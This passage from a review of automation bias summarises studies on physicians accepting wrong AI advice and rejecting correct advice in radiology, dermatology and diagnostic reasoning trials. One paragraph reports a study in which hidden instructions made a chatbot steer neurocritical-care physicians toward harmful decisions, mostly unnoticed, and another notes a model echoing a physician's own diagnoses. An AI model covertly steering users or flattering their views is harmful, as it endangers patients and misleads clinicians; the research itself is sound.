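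The answers also contained little bad advice to detect, since the physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for each model. Nobody had to decide whether to follow an answer. The study therefore can't show how either group would respond to a wrong drug dose stated confidently.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of drug advice, included many answers that its evaluators considered wrong. A beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged the same 70 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair by a physician and the other by ChatGPT.

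| Share of answers flagged as containing a factual error | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Physicians' answers | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |

The expert flagged the most errors and was the strictest about the physicians' answers, but the beginner flagged more of ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did. The difference between ChatGPT and the physicians was 40 points for the beginner and 39 for the expert, so by this measure the beginner distinguished them just as sharply. With one evaluator at each level, these differences could reflect personal habits as much as training. The three also agreed poorly about which answers contained errors, so some of them must have missed mistakes or flagged correct statements.

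## Doctors who follow wrong AI advice

Wrong advice barely lowered physicians' scores in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, but those physicians got few answers right on their own. Doctors who get more answers right on their own can get many of them wrong after bad advice. In experiments with X-rays, mammograms, skin lesions and written cases, doctors often followed wrong advice, even those with long experience and specialists working in their own field. Skill at the exact task usually reduces the problem, but a medical degree alone helps much less.

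### Radiologists and other doctors reading the same X-rays

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) separated medical training from task expertise by recruiting 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. Both groups look at chest X-rays in their work, but radiologists have much more training and practice in reading them.

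Each doctor saw eight X-rays, along with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis for each. The diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, while others read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The doctors could accept the diagnosis, accept it with a slight change, or reject it and give their own.

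Radiologists scored 40 percentage points higher when the advice was right, and the other doctors scored 38 points higher. Despite these similar gaps, the two groups accepted wrong advice at very different rates. Those rates can be calculated from the scores because the researchers counted every rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the doctor proposed instead.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
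|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Discernment | 41 points | 13 points |
| Doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |
| Doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |

The first three rows follow from the published figures. Among radiologists, 28.3% rejected both wrong diagnoses, 27.5% rejected neither, and the remaining 44.2% rejected one, so radiologists rejected about half of the wrong advice overall. Adding the 40-point difference between their scores on right and wrong advice gives the 90% for right advice. The other doctors did worse on both kinds of advice by similar amounts, so the difference between their two scores was nearly as large as the radiologists'.

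By this calculation, radiologists had about three times the discernment of doctors with the same basic medical training but less practice with X-rays. An internist who checks an AI's reading of a scan is therefore a much weaker safeguard than people might expect a doctor to be. Radiologists were also far from reliable, since they accepted wrong diagnoses as often as they rejected them.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". Two cases are too few to sort doctors into types. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would reject both and a quarter would accept both by chance, which is close to what happened. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience and attitude to AI, significantly predicted who was susceptible.

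Doctors partly noticed the bad advice. On a 7-point scale, radiologists rated its quality one point lower than that of good advice, and the other doctors rated it 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice labelled as AI about half a point lower, yet they followed it just as often as advice without the label. A hospital survey asking radiologists what they thought of the tool would therefore have missed their overreliance on it.

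The label made no difference to what doctors accepted, so the experiment by Gaube and colleagues is better evidence that doctors tend to follow any advice than that they are especially prone to follow AI. In a more recent experiment, described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty likewise adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. The Gaube experiment also had no group that worked without advice, so some doctors who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it on their own.

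In a follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians only correct advice. Some also saw a mark on the image showing where the problem was. The marks raised the accuracy of internal and emergency doctors by 5.7 points and brought them level with the radiologists, whose gain of 3.4 points could be due to chance. The marks apparently made up for some of the doctors' lack of practice. But a doctor who agreed with all the advice would have scored perfectly, so the study can't show whether the marks improved judgement or just made the advice more persuasive. A mark in the wrong place might mislead the same doctors most.

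### Whether years of practice help

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested people with a wider range of experience. Its 302 participants, from 41 countries, were mostly dermatologists or dermatologists in training. They sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then again with an AI's estimated probability for each diagnosis. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

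The researchers then changed the probabilities so that the AI favoured a random wrong diagnosis wherever it had been right. Among the 155 people who took this test, accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the normal AI but fell by a median of 6.3 points with the faulty one. Groups at every level of experience did worse, from those with less than a year of practice to those with more than ten. The loss was still modest, given that the AI's top diagnosis was now always wrong and anyone who always followed it would have got every case wrong. If these participants started near the overall average of 63.6%, they lost only about one right answer in ten.

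Experience affected when people changed their minds. The researchers treated a quick answer as a sign of confidence. When the AI's top diagnosis contradicted their own, experts switched in about 30% of cases when confident and 54% when not, although the margins of error overlap. Experts were usually right when they felt confident, so their confidence helped show when to ignore the AI. The least experienced participants tended to accept the AI's diagnosis over their own even when they felt confident.

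The effects were much larger in a study of mammogram reading. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that an AI had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions did not come from a working AI. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

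| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists got about five or six of the 12 mammograms right and the least experienced got two or three. If radiologists were copying the AI every time they gave a wrong rating, discernment was about 28 points in the very experienced group and zero in the inexperienced group. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because some radiologists would have chosen a different wrong category from the AI's.

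Dratsch told the RSNA, a radiologists' society, that the team had expected wrong advice to affect inexperienced readers most and was surprised that it also affected highly experienced ones. The size of the drop may overstate the harm. It is measured from readers' accuracy with correct suggestions, not their accuracy when working alone, so part of it is the benefit of the correct suggestions. An AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 images would also be a poor product, and radiologists who used it for longer might learn to distrust it.

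In one small study, wrong AI advice misled less experienced doctors but not the most experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these falsely flagged scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. One false alarm came from an artery that splits and rejoins, a natural variation that a very experienced reader is likely to have seen before. With only nine readers, though, two or three unusually stubborn experts could have produced this result.

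*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, found that automation bias declined gradually with experience. On its index, where a score above 1 means the AI tends to mislead people, medical students scored 1.4, doctors with up to five years of experience 1.2, and those with at least 11 years 0.9. A second index, which measures sticking to a wrong answer despite correct advice, also fell with experience. The experienced doctors therefore seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, not just harder to persuade.

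*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies of whether expertise affects how clinicians act on AI advice. Experts followed the advice less often than novices in four of the studies, and the other seven showed no clear relationship. Following the advice less often does not by itself show better judgement.

### Why experience did not predict who benefits

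The largest of these radiology studies seems to contradict the mammogram results. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Some radiologists became more accurate with the AI and others less. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists improved.

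The AI's accuracy did predict how its advice affected radiologists. When its estimate was within 20 percentage points of the truth, radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their estimates got worse by 17 points, so they clearly did not filter out these large errors. Such errors were rare, occurring in 371 estimates, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate group.

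Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of AI on each radiologist, not overreliance alone. Experienced radiologists may lose less from wrong advice but also gain less from right advice, because they already knew the answer. If these effects cancelled out, experience would not predict the net effect even though it protected against errors. The study is therefore compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' results, but it undermines any plan to decide who should use an AI based on years in practice.

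Radiologists who were more accurate on their own generally remained more accurate with the AI, so patients still benefited from having a more skilled radiologist.

A radiologist who has bad luck on a few cases looks weak at first and seems to improve on a second attempt, even if the AI doesn't help. To avoid mistaking this for a benefit of AI, Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. Weaker radiologists appeared to benefit most from AI when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, but the link between unaided skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

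### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Imaging systems usually offer a label or a probability, but a chatbot can also give reasons for a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether doctors catch a chatbot's mistakes. The trial, led from Lahore University of Management Sciences and later published in *NEJM AI*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

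Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional references, or both. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

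Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

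The true difference in the reasoning score could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 20 points, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The averages also understate the effect of the errors, because three of the second group's six cases contained none. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, its loss on the other three would be twice the average, or about 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 points in first-choice diagnoses.

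Looking at the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did. If the physicians who never looked lost no points, those who looked lost about 40 points in the reasoning score on the altered cases. This estimate is rough because noticing one error might have made a physician more careful, or slower, on the remaining cases.

The Lahore trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not make physicians immune to wrong AI advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because all the participants had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or far more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of warning cues, also enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

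The study also can't show whether an AI with errors is worse than no AI, because no group worked without one. The flawed recommendations helped on balance if the same physicians would have scored 65% alone, but did harm if they would have scored 80%. For the same reason, automation bias may not explain the whole gap between the groups. A physician who ignored a wrong recommendation still lacked the right answer that the other group could read, and might have scored lower for that reason alone.

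Real systems also rarely fail in half of all cases. If the loss on each flawed case stayed at 28 points, an AI that was wrong in one case out of ten would lower the average score by about 3 points compared with one that made no errors, but the smaller average loss would not make the patients in those cases any better off.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 225 physicians from 42 countries made decisions in their own specialty, neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injuries and similar conditions). Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to support correct decisions and one to steer towards harmful ones. With the steering instructions, harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience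 gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the steering instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model.

Errors from a model instructed to mislead are much harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, so the 49% does not predict what happens in ordinary use. It is still strong evidence against the idea that specialists will notice when a chatbot gives wrong advice in their own field.

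### Medical students and doctors without relevant knowledge

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then a diagnostic case. Students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

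Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than unchanged students did. The researchers conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. That may be true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, because students were asked how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had led them to the right diagnosis. A student who changed an answer because of the chatbot and then rated it as influential was answering accurately.

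The students who began with the lowest accuracy improved most, but the trap Yu and colleagues describe would produce this pattern even if the chatbot were useless. The study had no group that reconsidered the case without AI, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of a second look. Still, 26 students got worse, more than a quarter of those whose accuracy changed, which is a reminder that a tool can raise the average and harm a sizeable minority.

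Qualified doctors can be just as vulnerable to wrong AI advice when their knowledge doesn't help them answer the question. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians saw each result immediately after deciding whether to treat.

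The physicians generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the results that the drug worked equally well for everyone. This may be partly because acting on a label makes it look correct. A doctor who treats 90% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 60% of the others will see 65% of the first group recover and 50% of the second. To spot the error, the doctor has to compare only the treated patients in each group. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and physicians failed to notice that too.

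Anonymous internet users had behaved the same way in an earlier version of the task. Medical training apparently did not give the physicians a general habit of checking an AI's claims against results. Because the disease was invented, they also had no medical facts to check the labels against. The experiment therefore shows how much a doctor's expertise helps when the relevant knowledge is missing. A psychiatrist reading an AI's report on an X-ray has a similar but smaller gap in knowledge.

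### Why some studies find resilient doctors

Some doctors resist bad advice. Küper and colleagues found in 2025 that 223 dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, and relied little on the AI overall. By contrast, participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw, although they reported trusting them less. That paper suggests the dermatologists differed because they were specialists classifying images, while the nurses may have found written recommendations plausible or hard to verify.

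Differences in how easily doctors could check the advice probably explain much of the conflict. Tschandl and colleagues replaced right diagnoses with random wrong ones, some of which must have looked absurd to a dermatologist, and accuracy fell only a little. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, experts made the wrong diagnoses plausible and supplied findings to support them. Accuracy fell especially far on two X-rays where the problem was behind the heart or at the top of the lung, which readers often overlook. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, also reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify. An experiment with crude errors can therefore make doctors look safer than they would be with a good AI, whose remaining mistakes may be convincing.

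Doctors' starting skill affects how much accuracy they lose when AI advice is wrong. Those who would have been wrong anyway have little accuracy to lose, so they look resilient, like the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study. Doctors who are certain of the right answer also look resilient, because they can reject the bad advice. The largest losses should appear among doctors who would usually get a case right but are not sure enough to overrule the AI. Moderately difficult written cases and screening images put many doctors in this group.

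It may also matter whether doctors make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Tschandl and colleagues' participants did, whereas Gaube and colleagues' participants saw the proposed diagnosis from the start. Doctors tend to look at a case before asking a colleague about it, but software can display its answer before they have looked. The larger losses in the X-ray study fit the idea that seeing an answer early draws attention to evidence that supports it, but they don't prove it, because the two studies also used different images, errors and participants. When Xu and colleagues tested the order directly, people who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it more, and so did physicians. However, the differences were not statistically significant after adjustment for other characteristics.

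Time pressure is a plausible reason that doctors follow wrong AI advice, but there is little direct evidence for it. Gaube and colleagues told doctors to expect to spend 10 to 15 minutes on eight X-rays and all the questions, or less than two minutes per case. The Lahore physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and still became much less accurate, so haste can't be the whole explanation. Neither study varied the time available. Radiologists screening mammograms read one similar image after another, so they could be more tempted to accept a suggestion and move on than the doctors in any of these experiments.

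Evidence from actual care is thin and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians overruled most of the errors, but they accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

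*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help did not differ detectably from those of doctors without it, which suggests that doctors were not simply copying its assessments. But the trial included no planted errors, and doctors who wrote their own notes could still have missed the same things the chatbot missed.

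Practising doctors also face a legal risk that participants in online studies do not. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors who expect to defend a decision in court therefore have a reason to accept an AI's diagnosis even when they suspect it is wrong.

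## Doctors who reject correct AI advice

A doctor who ignored every AI suggestion would never follow wrong advice, but would also reject all the correct advice. That doctor would have zero discernment, as would one who accepted every suggestion. Scepticism is calibrated trust only if it is stronger when the advice is bad. Underreliance is also harder to notice than overreliance, because patients' notes often don't record a correct AI diagnosis that the doctor dismissed.

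### A trial in which AI barely helped

Much of the research on this problem responds to a trial from late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

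Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than physicians without it. That estimate is also imprecise (2 to 30 points) because it comes from three runs through six cases.

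The trial did not measure whether the physicians saw GPT-4's right answers and rejected them. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they used a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The physicians had no training in prompting and could ask whatever they liked, so some may never have received the right answer. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting would help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists other possible explanations, including that physicians stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. It points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

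The result also did not hold for every task, even with the same model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases, weighing treatments and tests against their risks. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Physicians using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from extra thought.

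### Whether doctors now gain more

Later trials changed how doctors and AI worked together, the doctors' training, or the model, and most found larger gains. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 other physicians using the cases and scoring from the trial by Goh and colleagues. These physicians pasted each case into a customised version of GPT-4, which largely removed the problem of poor prompts. The system analysed the case, listed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised each diagnosis.

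Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first and then revised after seeing it. The 75% baseline without AI comes from the second group's first answers, so some of that group's 7-point gain may come from a second look at the case rather than from the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group's scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

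Physicians who answered first may also have received less independent advice. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's own diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the physician's answer. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently, but the physician's answer seems to have influenced it anyway. If a doctor types a wrong diagnosis into a chatbot and asks for a second opinion, the chatbot may agree with it instead of giving correct advice.

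*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the largest gain, from a trial in Pakistan by the same Lahore researchers who later planted errors in a chatbot's advice. Among the 58 physicians who completed the trial, those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. As in the later trial, all the physicians had AI training, so it is unknown how much the training contributed to the gain. They also started far below the American physicians and had more room to improve.

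*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5's suggestions helped 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, diagnose difficult kidney cases. Participants could list three diagnoses per case, and the right one was on the list in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5's suggestions and 37.2% without. The comparison group had no other resources to consult, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would be in a hospital.

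| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| The Lahore trial | GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The rows use different cases and scales, so only the comparisons within each row mean much. Doctors now usually do better with AI than without it, but in all four trials they scored lower with it than the AI did alone. The gap in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance. Scoring below the AI is not inevitable, however. In the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model were more accurate than both the model alone and students without it.

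Better answers to written cases also may not mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians, to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and the adjusted difference could be due to chance. The officers may have ignored good advice, or the advice may have added little because treatment so rarely failed.

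### How often doctors turn down right answers

Bentegeac and colleagues counted how often doctors rejected correct advice, which can't be seen from total scores. GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis in 178 cases where the participant's first answer was wrong. Participants corrected their answer in 85 of these (48%) and stayed wrong in the other 93. They had little to lose by adding the AI's diagnosis to a list of three, which makes the 93 failures more striking. But participants were unpaid, and some may have skimmed the suggestion without weighing it.

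Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was right too, so this figure may overstate how well participants resisted bad advice. If GPT-5 was wrong in 23% of those cases, as it was overall, participants faced a wrong suggestion about 16 times and gave way once. Being able to list three diagnoses also protected them, as it did the physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment.

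Dermatology physicians were more willing to change their minds in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and their overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The questions were multiple-choice, which makes it easier for a doctor to recognise the right answer after seeing it.

Doctors can also miss correct AI advice by never asking for it. This has the same effect on a patient as rejecting the advice, but it needs a different remedy. In a 2026 trial, Wu and colleagues gave 101 physicians six cases each, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource the physician chose. Access to AI raised scores modestly, but only 72 of the physicians seem to have sent the supplied assistant a message, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per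 case.

The physicians often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the results would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own. The physicians therefore knew things the AI had missed, and that knowledge would have been lost if they had deferred to it completely. Leaving out a recommendation isn't always a rejection, though, since a busy doctor may consider a routine follow-up visit too obvious to write down.

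Doctors may gain little from AI because they were already accurate, not because they ignored its advice. In a study of stroke care, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, the share of correct treatment decisions rose with AI help from 60% to 85% among nonspecialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. The gain among expert specialists could be due to chance. The researchers think the experts were already too accurate to improve much.

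### Why confident people discount advice

Expertise can make people worse at using advice. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. But Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

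Wolczynski and colleagues also describe a 2021 study of physicians making diagnoses with AI, by Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed it were more likely to end up wrong. Novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice. Correct advice can improve a diagnosis only when the doctor's first answer was wrong, so a radiologist who ignores contradictory advice can get reassurance from the AI but can't use it to correct mistakes.

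According to research reviewed by Wolczynski and colleagues, people reject correct advice mainly because they are confident in their own competence. Those who feel capable give less weight to any adviser, human or machine. This is sensible if they really are more accurate than the adviser.

A simple model shows how much it matters whether the confidence is justified. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance that a patient has a disease, and the doctor takes a weighted average of the two. The doctor's own estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points and the AI's by 5. If their errors are unrelated and neither is consistently too high or too low, the typical error of the average is √((1 − *w*)² × 10² + *w*² × 5²), where *w* is the weight on the AI.

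| Weight on the AI's estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 (doctor alone) | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 (AI alone) | 5 |

The best weight on the AI's advice here is 0.8. A doctor who thinks the two are equally good will choose 0.5 and do much better than alone but slightly worse than the AI, which is the pattern in most of the trials. A very confident doctor who chooses 0.2 gets little benefit. If the doctor is instead off by 5 points and the AI by 10, the best weight is 0.2, which reduces the error to 4.5 points. The confident doctor chooses 0.2 in both cases, but the confidence is justified only in the second.

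Real diagnoses are rarely averages. Doctors and AI may also make the same mistakes because they learned from the same textbooks, which would reduce the benefit of combining them. The model also gives the AI the same weight in every case, whereas a discerning doctor would vary the weight from case to case.

### When the AI withholds some of its advice

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether self-described experts become more receptive to an AI's advice when it declines to answer some questions. This is called abstention, and systems usually do it when their answer would be unreliable. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed attention and comprehension checks. The advice was about personal finance, including credit cards, debt and retirement.

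Each participant made eight decisions, each with four or five options, two of which were good. They chose first, then saw the AI's message and could change their answer. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" for two decisions picked at random from the third to sixth, and participants had read that it would advise only when its input would help. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation. The recommendation was always a good option.

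| Switched to the AI's recommendation | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15 points among the self-rated experts and lowered it by 5 among everyone else. The 5-point drop could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant (p = 0.027, or 0.016 with further adjustments). Self-rated expertise predicted how people reacted to abstention, but their actual accuracy on the questions did not.

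Abstention may have worked by preventing a decline in acceptance. When the self-rated experts' initial choice was poor and the AI always advised, their acceptance of its advice fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later. This fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). When the AI could abstain, acceptance went from 61% to 67%, and the later gap between the two groups was significant (p = 0.013).

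The researchers attribute the effect to the mental burden confident people face when they have to keep reconciling the AI's advice with their own views. Self-rated experts did report less burden with abstention (2.1 on a 5-point scale, compared with 2.6 without it). But the lower burden explained only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Participants also rated their burden after they had decided whether to accept the advice.

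Some of the rejections did no harm, because participants who had already picked one good option lost nothing by refusing to swap it for the other. In an exploratory analysis, abstention improved the experts' final accuracy relative to other participants, so at least some of the extra acceptance was useful. But because all the advice was good, the experiment can't show whether abstention made the experts more discerning or just more willing to accept any advice. The experiment also didn't include doctors, whose confidence is usually better justified than that of people who rate themselves highly in an online survey.

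### A higher threshold or better discernment

"Experts trust AI less" can describe two quite different people. One demands more persuasion before accepting any advice, so they reject more wrong advice and more right advice. The other recognises wrong advice and rejects mainly that. In this invented example, half of the advice is right:

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Overall acceptance | Discernment |
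|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| Doctor with a higher threshold | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Doctor with better discernment | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |

Both doctors accept half of the advice, and they might give identical answers to a trust questionnaire. Only their separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice distinguish them. The difference matters most when the AI is accurate. If it were right 90 times in 100, the doctor with the higher threshold would reject three more wrong answers than the layperson, but also 27 more right ones.

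A change in the reader's threshold for accepting advice can by itself alter the discernment score a little. Suppose right advice looks, on average, one standard deviation more convincing to a reader than wrong advice. With a low threshold, the reader might accept 93% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice, a difference of 24 points. With a moderate threshold, the rates would be 69% and 31%, a difference of 38 points, and with a strict one, 31% and 7%, a difference of 24 again. The reader's ability to tell right advice from wrong is the same in all three cases. There is clearer evidence that one group has better discernment than another if it accepts more right advice and less wrong advice, because a change of threshold alone would move both rates in the same direction.

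Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues met that standard when compared with internal and emergency doctors. The radiologists in Jussupow and colleagues' study seem instead to have had a higher threshold for accepting advice, because they resisted wrong advice better than novices but also ignored more of the correct advice. The same may be true of the physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment, who relied less than students on both kinds of advice, and of physicians who rate an answer lower once they learn that an AI wrote it.

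One person's threshold can also vary from case to case. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the AI cited medical texts, and physicians judged whether each text supported the AI's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | Abandoned a right first answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) |
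| None does | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) |

Physicians who saw no support in the citations were hard to mislead, but they also rejected two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Those who did see support accepted far more advice of both kinds, perhaps because their threshold for accepting it had dropped. They may also have become less discerning, since the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice was 12 points, compared with 26 points without perceived support, although the data on wrong advice cover only 48 decisions. The citations may not have caused the change, because physicians rated them after seeing the AI's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

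## Whether technical knowledge or training in AI protects users

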